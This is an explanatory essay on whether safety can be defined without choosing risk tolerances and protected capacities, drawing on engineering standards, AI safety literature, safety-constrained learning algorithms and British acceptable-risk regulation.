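# Can safety be defined without deciding which risks are acceptable and which capacities are worth preserving?

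## What engineers, standards and AI researchers mean by safe

Safety is the condition of being protected from harm. Engineers and regulators call the things they build or license safe, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now say the same of their systems, but they rarely mean that nobody will get hurt. Most buyers would call a sturdy household stepladder safe, even though people fall from stepladders and a few die. Anyone who calls one safe seems to have already decided how much danger is acceptable in a ladder and which losses count against it, surely including a broken hip and perhaps a scratched floor. Engineers, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether safety can be defined without making those two decisions. The answer matters to anyone who has to write a safety target for an advanced AI system.

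Medicines raise the same question, because doctors prescribe them knowing that they will harm a few patients. In the 1960s researchers were asking whether the contraceptive pill caused blood clots. An advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration wrote in 1966 that it had found no adequate scientific data proving the pill unsafe, and a follow-up report in 1969 openly included the pill's benefits in the judgement. In *Increasing Public Participation in Controversies Involving Hazards* (1985), the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo uses the case to distinguish assessing a hazard, which here means finding out whether the pill causes clots and how often, from evaluating it, which means weighing those clots against the pill's benefits to the women who take it.

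### Basic terms

A *hazard* is a source or condition that could lead to harm, such as a worn rubber foot on a ladder on a wet floor. *Harm* is a loss or setback to someone or something that matters, such as the climber's broken wrist. People disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers began with bodily injury and property damage, and some writers on AI would add discrimination or loss of privacy.

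*Risk* is the possibility of harm, which engineers usually describe by how likely and how severe the harm is. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, breaks likelihood into three parts. For the ladder, these are how often someone climbs it, how often a foot slips, and whether the climber can grab a shelf in time. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) gives an example in which the hazard is a language model that produces biased text which harms some groups more than others. To describe the risk, it rates the hazard's severity as "critical", because several people could suffer physical or mental injury, and its likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten.

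Under this definition, each risk belongs to one particular harm, so engineers can work through a ladder's risks one at a time. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on defence systems, points out that this method is not enough when nobody can foresee every event, so engineers also need an aggregate risk figure for the whole system. An AI assistant that accepts any request from anyone is closer to that situation than a ladder is.

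*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A manufacturer can widen the ladder's base, add a handrail and print a warning on the side, and somebody will still fall. (The order is deliberate: ISO/IEC put safer design first, guards second and information for users last, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions.)

*Risk tolerance* is the most risk someone will accept, and it can be expressed as a number. According to a survey cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the UK Health and Safety Commission treated a likelihood of one in ten thousand per year as unacceptable, and one in a million as acceptable, for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society or an individual will withstand,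 from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act.

The last concept is the *baseline*, the state of affairs we compare an outcome with to decide whether something was lost. The studies of the pill looked for *excess* clots, meaning more clots than women would have had without it. The same number of cases would have looked different if the researchers had compared the pill with pregnancy, which also raises the risk of clots. Choosing a baseline is also a problem in AI. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) objects to using clinicians' past performance as the main benchmark for clinical AI, since that record may be a poor guide to new or unforeseen situations.

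### Definitions that contain a limit

The best-known definition comes from William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), the result of a US National Academy of Sciences study. Lowrance wrote that a thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable. This definition implies a division of labour, which Harold L. Davis spelled out in *Public safety*, a September 1976 editorial on the book in *Physics Today*. Davis wrote that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk, not evaluate safety, and that the public or its representatives then decide whether the risk is acceptable. He added that policymakers could not yet make that decision well for nuclear power, because nobody had completed the risk-benefit analyses for nuclear, coal and the other competing sources.

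Read literally, Lowrance's sentence implies that a ladder with a hidden crack is safe for as long as its buyers, unaware of the crack, judge its risks acceptable. Standards bodies dealt with this by separating the estimate of risk from the judgment of whether that risk is acceptable. The first edition of Guide 51, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), distinguished "evaluating risk", an empirical and scientific activity, from "judging safety", which depends on the society concerned. Under that scheme, the ladder's buyers evaluate its risk wrongly, so their judgment that it is safe is also mistaken.

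ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects*, has had three editions, and writers sometimes cite the wording of one with the date of another. The second edition appeared in 1999 and the third in 2014.

| Edition | Definition of safety | What counts as harm | On absolute safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" | Physical injury, damage to health or property | There is none; a product can only be relatively safe |
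| 1999 | "freedom from unacceptable risk" | The same, plus damage to the environment | There is none; a product can only be relatively safe |
| 2014 | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | The same, but "injury" in place of "physical injury" | Some level of risk is inherent in products and systems |

A note in the 2014 edition makes "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" synonyms, so that edition's change of wording matters less than it may seem. Both versions are still in use. In Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, one entry for *safety* (2023) uses "risk that is not tolerable" and adds that such risk should be defined case by case, while another entry for *safety* keeps "unacceptable risk".

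In practice, the definition determines when to stop reducing risk. Under the Guide's 2014 edition, the assessor first identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones such as children, then sets out the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards over the product's whole life, and estimates the risk from each. If a risk is not tolerable, the designers reduce it and the assessment starts again. The process ends when every risk is tolerable, and the product is then safe in the Guide's sense. The limit comes from outside this process, since tolerable risk is what people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society".

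ISO and IEC knew that most people take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. Their 2014 text calls this a misunderstanding and advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) quotes the Cambridge Dictionary, which is closer to the common meaning. It defines safety as a state where one is "not in danger or at risk" and doesn't mention an acceptable amount of risk.

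Individual industries have their own versions of the engineering definition. In aviation, safety is the state in which operators have reduced risks to an acceptable level and keep them there, according to a training slide from the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen. Carmakers use "absence of unreasonable risk". A survey of terminology summarised in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable by society's valid moral concepts. Koopman (2025), an engineer who works on automated vehicles, thinks the carmakers' definition is too weak a standard. He reads it as meaning only that a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled, and compares it to requiring that food be non-toxic rather than edible.

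Habli applies this tradition to AI. He defines AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which adds "caused by the use of AI" to the 1990 wording of Guide 51, and he credits Lowrance for the underlying idea. Most of the new difficulty comes from the added cause, because AI can cause harm directly, as when it steers a car, or indirectly, as when it advises a doctor who then makes the decision. Habli also uses the word "use" to place safety in a whole system and its setting, including the people around it, so safety cannot be judged from the algorithm alone. He asks to whom a risk is acceptable and given what else, and he wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to help answer. Because freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely certain, he says any claim of safety should come with a degree of confidence.

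Lowrance, ISO/IEC and Habli all give *relative definitions*, under which something is safe if its risk is within a tolerated level. An *absolute definition* takes safe to mean free from harm, without specifying a tolerated level. The engineer Nancy Leveson, for example, defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses.

### Security and alignment

Writing about AI often uses "security", which concerns deliberate attack, as a stand-in for "safety". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intention: a safe system avoids causing unintended harm, and a secure one withstands people who are trying to subvert it. The paper illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy channel. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental corruption. It is useless against an intruder, who can alter the message and compute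 a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Failures of security and safety can still occur together, as when an attacker takes control of an automated car (a failure of security) and crashes it (a failure of safety).

Khlaaf instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety protects the surroundings from the system, and security protects the system from its surroundings. For a ladder or a brake, this test nearly always gives the same answer as the test of intention. The two tests give different answers when someone deliberately uses a working AI model to harm other people. That looks like a security matter by intention, but it is a safety matter by direction, since the harm flows outward from the system. Usage also varies. Lin and colleagues report that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety,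 while Guide 51 covers only misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. A safety target for an AI system therefore has to state whether it covers deliberate misuse.

Many AI researchers treat alignment, the property of a system that pursues the goals people intended for it, as the core of safety. Khlaaf objects. She calls an intended goal a *system requirement*, a statement of what the system should do to satisfy the people who want it, whereas safety starts from the harm that the system may cause while doing exactly that. In her example, the system requirement for an automated car is that it moves into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always meets the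 system requirement could still break the safety requirement every day. Khlaaf argues that developers who equate safety with a system "meeting its intent" excuse themselves from looking for harms that a system causes while working as intended. She would require a separate risk assessment however good the intention.

Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, calls an AI system safe if it shows no harmful behaviour beyond what its intended purpose requires, so that only malfunctions count against it. He accepts that an AI agent terrorists use to attack power or water systems may therefore be "perfectly safe" if it never malfunctions, though plainly unethical. He argues that also requiring a permissible purpose would make safety depend on a moral standard and blur two ideas that should stay separate. Baum also distinguishes perfect safety, which means no harmful malfunctions in the intended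 and foreseeable settings, from sufficient safety, which means few enough harmful malfunctions in a wide enough range of settings.

Baum's usage preserves a distinction engineers need, between a machine that failed and a machine that someone used for a bad purpose. But a standard that the terrorists' agent could pass would not protect the residents whose water supply has stopped. Khlaaf's usage is better suited to a target meant to protect the public. The two writers differ more in vocabulary than in substance, since Baum also denies that a system is harmless to others just because it works as intended.

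### Writing the target before the test

Engineers often present the evidence for a system in a *safety case*, which Koopman describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. Someone has to specify the application, the environment and what counts as acceptably safe before testing can start. The first two are hard to specify for a general-purpose AI model. Habli observes that developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, and Khlaaf holds that, without defined operating conditions, the number of possible uses makes the risk of such models intractable to evaluate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that nobody can answer "How safe is safe enough?" until society has settled on a trade-off between risk and benefit. That discussion was largely missing from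 AI governance when the paper appeared in 2025.

Without an agreed target, people can also agree on the facts but disagree about whether a technology is safe. In a blog post on what it means for AI to be safe, Crawford (2023) sorts technologies by who can use them without undue danger. Trained professionals can fly an airliner, and most adults can drive a car with some instruction. He points out that if AI belongs in either of these categories, one person can correctly call it safe because experts know how to avoid the pitfalls, while another can correctly call it dangerous because a malicious user could do great damage.

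Suppose an evaluator finds a model giving dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 50,000. Under an absolute target that forbids such advice, the model fails. Under a relative target, it passes if that rate is within the limit. If nobody has written a target, the evaluator can't tell whether the model has passed or failed.

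## The argument that a verdict of safe rests on two choices

Besides a limit on how often the medical model may give dangerous advice, its evaluator needs to know what counts as dangerous, for instance whether to include advice that leaves a patient healthy but £500 poorer. The argument that she can't reach a verdict without settling both questions has five steps:

1. Every useful system has some chance of causing some harm.
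2. So a yes-or-no verdict on whether a system is safe needs a risk tolerance.
3. Harm is the loss of something that matters, so the verdict also needs a list of *protected capacities*, meaning the abilities and conditions, of a person or a society, whose loss counts as harm.
4. Facts about the system determine neither the tolerance nor the list.
5. So the verdict depends on two choices that somebody has to make.

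If this is right, nobody can certify a system as safe on test results alone.

### How each premise could fail

Engineers have long assumed that every useful thing carries some risk. *On Acceptable Risk*, an article in the workplace-safety magazine EHS Today, quotes Lowrance's reason, that one can't think of anything that could not cause harm under some circumstances. But failing to think of an exception is weak evidence that none exists, and a single useful system with no chance of causing harm would refute the premise. Habli makes the weaker claim that avoiding harm completely is rarely feasible. That is enough for the argument, because people write safety targets for hazardous systems such as power stations, not for nearly harmless objects.

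The most likely exception is software that comes with a mathematical proof. A programmer can prove that a lift controller never opens the doors between floors. But the proof covers only that harm, not a passenger tripping on the sill, and it assumes that the sensors report the lift's position correctly. To refute the premise, a proof would have to cover every harm and hold for the lift as installed.

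Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, make a similar point about machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data. They write that nobody can guarantee, in general, that such a program will never behave undesirably. Some program might be harmless without anyone being able to show it, but an evaluator still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

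The premise about tolerance would fail if someone found a sensible yes-or-no verdict that didn't depend on how likely the harm was. Calling a plant safe whenever an inspector has signed a form wouldn't count, because that isn't a sensible test. The more promising candidates contain a limit. If a new system must be no more dangerous than the old one, the old system's accident rate is the limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* also describes the aim of safety as reducing residual risk as far as is reasonably tolerable or practicable. Engineers who follow that rule need no number in advance, but somebody has to decide when a further safeguard costs too much. An absolute definition sets the limit at zero, which no useful system can meet if every useful system carries some risk.

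An evaluator could also report how dangerous the system is without giving a yes-or-no verdict. That avoids the premise without refuting it, and whoever commissioned the report still has to decide whether to switch the system on.

The premise that every harm involves a loss has an apparent counterexample. A patient who wakes during an operation, feels pain for a minute and then forgets it seems to have been harmed, though afterwards nothing is missing from her life. One can reply that she lost her freedom from pain for that minute, but this works only if "loss" covers any change for the worse. The premise then amounts to the claim that somebody must say which changes are for the worse, which is enough for the argument.

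Writers on AI list different things for safety to protect. Khlaaf says that safety typically aims to protect human lives, the natural environment or monetary assets. Lin and colleagues name individuals, environments and institutions. Suppose an AI system sends a court so many worthless filings that its judges stop hearing cases. This is a harm on Lin and colleagues' list, which includes institutions, but on Khlaaf's list it counts only once somebody loses money or dies as a result. Lin and colleagues also don't say how much risk is acceptable, so a reader can't use their definition to decide whether a system that disables a court once in a million uses is safe.

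Car safety is an example of how long the list can become. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out that a car safety standard may focus on the driver, also cover passengers such as small children and people with disabilities, or extend to pedestrians. A larger car may please its buyer but endanger everyone else on the road. They also ask whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. They broadly define safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment. This definition sets no level of acceptable harm, but they add that ensuring safety in practice requires acceptable risk thresholds for each sector. The harms people would accept in a school differ drastically from those they would accept in a hospital.

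To refute the premise about facts, someone would have to derive a tolerance or a list from the system's wiring diagrams, failure records and test logs. Engineers can use these to estimate that a certain transformer will explode once in 10,000 years, but not to determine whether that is rare enough. A survey might show that the residents accept that risk, but this is a fact about the residents, and letting the survey decide is a further choice. Even someone who believes that one tolerance is objectively morally correct can accept the premise, because that moral truth is not a fact about the transformer.

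Habli would object that this separates fact from choice too neatly. He holds that risk itself is a social construct, shaped by uncertainties that are hard to quantify. The objection has some merit, because before engineers can estimate how often a grid's control system kills people, somebody has to decide whether to count deaths that follow sabotage by an employee. If Habli is right, the verdict depends on more than two choices, which strengthens the conclusion.

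The conclusion follows from the premises, but it matters more in some cases than in others. A system certain to kill everyone in a city would fail at any limit short of certainty, so nobody would need to debate the limit. The choices matter in practice when people could reasonably defend limits or lists that lead to different verdicts.

### A definition with blanks to fill in

The argument suggests a way of writing the definition so that both choices are visible. Call one complete choice of protected capacities, baseline and tolerances the *settings*. Then:

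> A system *s* is safe at given settings if, for every protected capacity *c*, the probability that *s* causes a loss of *c* relative to the baseline is at most the tolerance for *c*.

In symbols, *s* is safe when P(*s* causes a loss of *c* relative to *b*) ≤ *t*(*c*) for every *c* on the list, where *b* is the baseline and *t*(*c*) is the tolerance for *c*. The baseline is also a choice, but it belongs with the list because it determines what counts as a loss of *c*.

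Adding a capacity to the list or lowering a tolerance can change a verdict from safe to unsafe, but not the reverse. If the list is empty or every tolerance is 1, everything counts as safe. If the list covers every harm and every tolerance is zero, nothing useful counts as safe.

The definition has no separate place for severity, but a writer can include it by listing losses of different sizes, each with its own tolerance. "Nobody dies" could have a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, and "fewer than a hundred people die" a tolerance of 1 in 10 million. A writer who cares about the total risk also has to add an entry for it, because small risks add up. If a system can cause a loss in ten independent ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one loss is about 1 in 1,000.

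The definition doesn't include benefits. They may influence which tolerances people choose, but once the tolerances are fixed, a system can't become safe by being useful. An action can therefore be unsafe and still worth taking, as when an engineer wades into a flooded substation to reach a trapped colleague.

Thomas and colleagues built something very close to this definition into working algorithms. Ordinarily, the designer of a learning algorithm gives it a single score to maximise, such as the accuracy of its predictions. They add constraints that the user fills in. For each kind of undesirable behaviour, the user supplies a measure *g*, on which any value above zero is undesirable, and a number δ, the highest admissible probability of getting such a value. The algorithm *a*, given data *D*, must then satisfy

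P(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Algorithms of this kind are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The designer has to make the guarantee work for a class of measures without knowing which one the user will choose.

One experiment used the entrance exam results of 43,303 students to predict each student's university grades. Three standard methods predicted grades that were much too high for men and too low for women. The user chose to measure undesirable behaviour by the gap between the average errors for the two sexes. With about 95% probability, the Seldonian algorithms kept that gap within 0.05. This guarantee covers only the gap between the sexes, so a user worried about errors for poorer students would have had to add another measure.

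Another experiment, on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, shows where a tolerance can come from. The algorithm looks for a better rule for dosing insulin, and the behaviour to avoid is an increase in episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. In the simplest version, each day scores −1 if the undesirable event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and *g* is the old rule's average score minus the new rule's. The average score is just the rate of bad days with a minus sign in front, so

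*g* = (rate of bad days under the new rule) − (rate of bad days under the old rule).

Requiring *g* ≤ 0 therefore means the new rule may cause no more bad days than the old one. If the patient had low blood sugar on 6% of days under the old rule, the tolerance is 6%. In 200 simulated trials, the Seldonian algorithm never switched to a rule that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its score penalised low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm "safe" across these trials, and the word has a precise meaning once the settings are specified.

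In this example, the 6% limits how often harm may happen. The δ limits the chance that the algorithm picks a rule that breaks the 6% limit, which it might do because it has seen too little data. A tolerance for harm therefore needs a second limit to account for *epistemic uncertainty*, meaning doubt about the probabilities themselves that comes from limited knowledge.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models that developers train on people's judgements of their answers. The user supplies a tolerance for harmfulness and a confidence level. The method chooses a candidate model with one part of the data, then uses another part to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the candidate's unsafe behaviour. If that estimate is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. (A related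 method, Safe RLHF, fixes the tolerance at zero, which is still a choice of tolerance.)

Neither method can supply the list. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not deal with undesirable behaviour the user never thought of.

### Three ways to run a city's power supply

An invented example shows how much can turn on the settings. A city is choosing between three ways to run its electricity grid. Under option A, an AI system runs the grid alone. Under option B, the system advises the staff, who operate the switches themselves. Option C is like B but has a worse interface, so the staff misread the advice more often. The city's engineers estimate two chances for each year of operation:

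| Option | Chance of a deadly failure | Chance that staff lose the ability to run the grid by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A: acts alone | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 |
| B: advises staff | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| C: advises through a worse interface | 5 in 10,000 | 0.1 |

A is ten times less likely than B to kill anyone. But staff who never touch the controls will probably forget how to use them. Which options are safe depends on the limits the city sets:

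| Limit on deadly failure | Limit on lost skill | Safe options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | none | A and B |
| 1 in 100,000 | none | A |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | B |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | none |

The engineers' estimates are the same in every row. A council that cares only about deaths and sets a strict limit will buy A and reject B as unsafe. A council that accepts ten times that chance of a deadly failure, but wants to keep a workforce that can run the grid by hand, will buy B and reject A. In the last row every option fails, so the city has to relax a limit, do without the AI system or ask for a better design. It might buy A and have the staff run the grid by hand one day a month, which should lower the 0.9.

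Whether B meets the limit also depends on the period the limit covers. If B's chance of losing the skill stays at 0.1 every year, the chance that the staff have lost it after three years is about 0.27. B therefore meets a limit of 0.2 for each year but exceeds the same limit for the first three years.

The verdict also depends on how confident the council needs to be in the estimate. Nobody could have observed a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year directly. Using operating records alone, the engineers would need about 300,000 years of running such grids without a deadly failure to show with 95% confidence that A's rate is below that figure. They must have calculated the estimate from the failure rates of parts and assumptions about how the parts interact. Suppose their cautious upper estimate for A is 1 in 5,000. A passes the council's limit of 1 in 10,000 if the limit applies to the best estimate,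 but fails if it applies to the cautious one.

### Comparisons that hold at every setting

B is at least as safe as C whatever limits the council chooses. B is less likely to kill anyone and no more likely to make the staff lose their skill, so B meets any pair of limits that C meets. The council can reject C in favour of B without agreeing on a tolerance or deciding whether manual skill deserves protection.

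One system is at least as safe as another at every setting only if it does at least as well on every capacity that might be listed. If B were worse than C on even one capacity, someone could list only that capacity and set the tolerance between the two systems' probabilities, so that C would pass and B would fail. A and B each do worse than the other on at least one capacity, so the choice between them depends on the settings.

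"Every capacity that might go on the list" is a demanding condition. Suppose B's better interface works by recording the operators' eye movements. If someone proposes privacy as a protected capacity, B no longer beats C at every setting. The ranking also has to hold for every baseline people might propose.

The longer the list of capacities, the less often one system will beat another on all of them. If a separate coin toss decided which system did better on each capacity, one of the two would win on every capacity in half of all pairs when the list had two capacities, but in only 1 pair out of 512 when it had ten. Complete wins will usually be more common among real systems, because a careless design tends to make many things worse at once.

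Some verdicts also stay the same when people disagree about the limits. If the limit on deadly failure is at least 1 in 10,000 but below 5 in 10,000, and the limit on lost skill is at least 0.1 but below 0.9, then A fails on skill, C fails on deaths and B passes. Council members who prefer different limits within these ranges don't need to resolve that disagreement, because they already agree on the verdict.

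But a comparison alone can't show that a system is safe. B may be too dangerous to switch on even though it is better than C.

### Relative is not the same as arbitrary

People who hear that safety is relative may take this to mean any of three things:

- The definition of "safe" contains open variables.
- Verdicts change when people fill in those variables differently.
- No way of filling them in is better justified than any other.

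The argument supports the claims about variables and verdicts, and the power supply example illustrates both. But the argument doesn't show that every choice is as good as any other. Legislatures decide speed limits, yet a limit of 130 kilometres per hour outside a primary school would still be a bad decision. The fact that a verdict depends on a choice would imply that no choice is better justified only if choices about values can't be better or worse justified at all. That is a large claim about ethics, and the five steps don't establish it.

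Some choices about which risks to accept and what to protect are easier to defend than others. A council would struggle to justify accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a hundred people but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one. A developer would struggle to justify looking at the test results first and then choosing a limit that its own system just met. Someone would need a very unusual reason to protect the paint on the substation doors but not the eyesight of the workers inside.

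Facts can count for or against a setting even though they don't determine it. Suppose the engineers estimated A's chance of a deadly failure on the assumption that staff could take over in an emergency. Once the staff had lost that skill, the real chance would be higher than 1 in 100,000, so even a council that cared only about deaths would have a good reason to protect manual skill. If the estimate already allowed for unskilled staff, this reason would disappear, and someone who still wanted the skill on the list would have to argue that it matters for its own sake or as a defence against failures nobody has modelled.

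Habli's position also shows that a person can treat safety as relative without treating it as arbitrary. He wants the people affected to help judge a risk, which would have little point if every answer were equally well justified.

The argument also leaves open whether there is one correct set of tolerances. Several limits might be equally defensible, and the people who write a target may have to pick one just so that everyone works to the same number.

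### Two objections

A critic might call the argument trivial, since calling someone tall also requires a standard. A man of 1.80 metres is tall for a jockey and short for a professional basketball player, but no one thinks this shows anything deep about height.

The critic is right that other words besides "safe" need a standard, but "safe" differs from "tall" in two ways. Heights lie on a single scale, so changing the standard for "tall" never changes which of two people is taller, whereas switching from a list that contains only deaths to one that contains only manual skill reverses the order of A and B. We can also find out whether a man is tall for a jockey by measuring other jockeys, but comparing a ladder with the others in a shop doesn't show whether it is safe, because if they are all rotten, even the least rotten one is unsafe.

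How people use the word "safe" doesn't settle how much risk it allows. Max Boholm, Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson studied the everyday use of "safe", "secure" and "risky" in a 2015 article, whose abstract appears on the food-safety blog barfblog. They found that people often use these adjectives in the comparative, as in "safer", and took this as evidence against reading them as all-or-nothing. This is good evidence that safety comes in degrees, but weaker evidence that something can be called safe while still carrying some risk, because people also say that one glass is fuller than another, even though a full glass has no room left.

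Even if it is trivial that a verdict of safe rests on two choices, forgetting it can do damage. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that, because society has not agreed on how much AI risk to tolerate, AI developers have been able to use an altered definition of safety to promote frameworks that depart from established military standards. Asking a developer "safe at what settings?" at least makes it state them.

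The other objection is that the argument, even if correct, doesn't answer the original question. A council that wants A and a council that wants B can both adopt the definition with blanks, and neither has to decide anything about deaths or skills to understand it. So people can define safety without choosing a tolerance or a list.

This is true of the definition as a formula, and Thomas and colleagues' framework is a working example, since they wrote it before any user had chosen a measure of harm. But the formula isn't entirely neutral. It sets a separate limit for each loss, so a very low chance of death can't make up for a high chance of lost skill. Someone who would rather add up all the losses on one scale will want a different formula.

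The formula also isn't a safety target. A council that adopted it without filling in the blanks would have a definition of safety, but its engineers still couldn't say whether B was safe.

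## Acceptable risk: where the tolerance comes from

Anyone who sets a safety target has to decide how much risk to tolerate. People have based that decision on the risks the public already lives with, a comparison of costs and benefits, the standards of a profession, and what the people in danger would agree to bear.

Suppose a water company stores chlorine gas near a village of 2,000 people. Its engineers estimate that each villager has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of dying in a leak. For £200,000 a year, the company could cut that chance to 1 in a million by enclosing the store and fitting scrubbers, which remove chlorine from escaping air. The company has to decide whether the store is safe enough without these measures.

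### Methods of setting a limit

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr looked for the limit of acceptable risk in accident statistics. He assumed that society had, through long trial and error, found a roughly acceptable balance of risk and benefit for familiar activities. He concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those they don't choose, such as electricity supply.

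The villagers didn't choose the chlorine, so the company might compare it with electricity. The yearly risk of death from electricity in Britain is around one in a million, according to *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace-safety regulator. By that standard the store is twenty times too dangerous. But traffic kills roughly 1 in 40,000 people in Britain each year, and the store is slightly safer than that. The statistics don't show which comparison is right.

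Starr's method also treats whatever people put up with as acceptable to them. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought the existing risks were too high. People may live beside a chlorine store because they have never heard of it or can't afford to move.

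An economist would instead put a monetary value on preventing a death and buy only the safeguards that are worth more than they cost. At present the village can expect 2,000 × 1/50,000 = 0.04 deaths per year, or one every 25 years on average. The scrubbers would reduce this to 0.002, preventing 0.038 deaths per year. If the company values each prevented death at £2 million, the scrubbers are worth £76,000 per year, well below their cost of £200,000. The store is therefore acceptable by this method but not by the comparison with electricity, although both use the same estimate of the danger. The method assumes that lives and money can be measured on one scale, and that a saving for the company's customers can make up for a danger to the villagers.

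The company could also follow a professional code, which might require an alarm and a minimum distance from houses. Such standards can be less factual than they look, because an expert's figure may depend on what firms can manage as well as on what makes people ill. In 2001 HSE had two kinds of limit for harmful substances in workplace air. Where scientists could find a level of exposure with no observed ill effects, they applied an uncertainty factor to it to get a limit, which HSE adopted only if employers could meet it through good practice. For substances with serious effects and no identifiable safe level, HSE normally set the limit at whatever was reasonably practicable in the job where exposure was hardest to control.

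In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and two co-authors examined formal analysis, professional judgement and comparison with existing risks as ways of deciding which risks are acceptable, and found none of them adequate alone. They argued that people accept options, not risks. The villagers might gladly accept a 1 in 50,000 chance of death from chlorine if the only alternative were untreated water, but even 1 in a million would be hard to justify if ultraviolet lamps could disinfect the water for the same price.

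If every villager had to consent, any one of them could veto the waterworks, even though asking for consent seems more respectful than adding up the villagers' gains and losses. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tries to avoid this problem in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from each person's right not to be put in danger by others, and allows an exception when the danger is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from having roads.

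If all the chlorinated water goes to a city across the hill, the villagers bear the danger and the city gets the benefit. The cost-benefit total is the same, but Hansson would object unless the villagers gained from some wider arrangement. His criterion accounts for how risks and benefits are distributed, which the total leaves out, but it doesn't produce a number, and people can disagree about which arrangements are fair.

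### Britain's tolerability limits

British regulators mix these methods. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so, and in the introduction it quotes his view that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. It later extended the scheme from nuclear power to other hazards at work.

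HSE sorts risks into three bands. It normally rules out an *unacceptable* risk whatever its benefits. Society is willing to live with a *tolerable* risk for its benefits, provided somebody controls it properly. A *broadly acceptable* risk is so low that inspectors rarely pursue it.

HSE stresses that tolerable doesn't mean acceptable. Engineers who follow ISO/IEC's guide can stop once a risk is tolerable, but in Britain they still have to consider further safeguards. HSE gives these figures:

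| What the figure limits | Level per year | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker: unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | Derived for the activities hardest to control; reflects international agreements |
| Death of a member of the public: unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 | Others impose the risk on them in the wider interest of society |
| Death of anyone: broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1 million | Tiny beside a background risk of about 1 in 100 |
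| One accident killing 50 or more: intolerable above | 1 in 5,000 | Ministers judged a similar risk just tolerable |
| Death of a resident in most new housing near a chemical plant: HSE advises against building above | 1 in 100,000 | Refusing permission is relatively cheap |

The limit for 50 deaths comes from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on them, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE used that decision as a guide for other major industrial sites, though it warns that the resulting limit may not suit burst dams or crowds in sports stadiums.

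The villagers' risk of 1 in 50,000 from the chlorine store is within HSE's tolerable band, so the store can stay if the company takes every reasonable precaution. But if a builder proposed a new housing estate in the same village, HSE would advise the planners against it. Although the gas is equally dangerous to old and new residents, HSE applies a stricter limit to new houses because stopping them costs relatively little, while making an existing site safer can cost a lot.

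HSE still publishes the document as an account of how its inspectors evaluate risks, and says that the average employer isn't expected to consult it. But Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, report that companies widely use its numbers to set the boundaries of their own bands.

The upper limits rarely make a difference, according to HSE, because most British industries keep risks well below them. More of the pressure on employers comes from a legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safeguard only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

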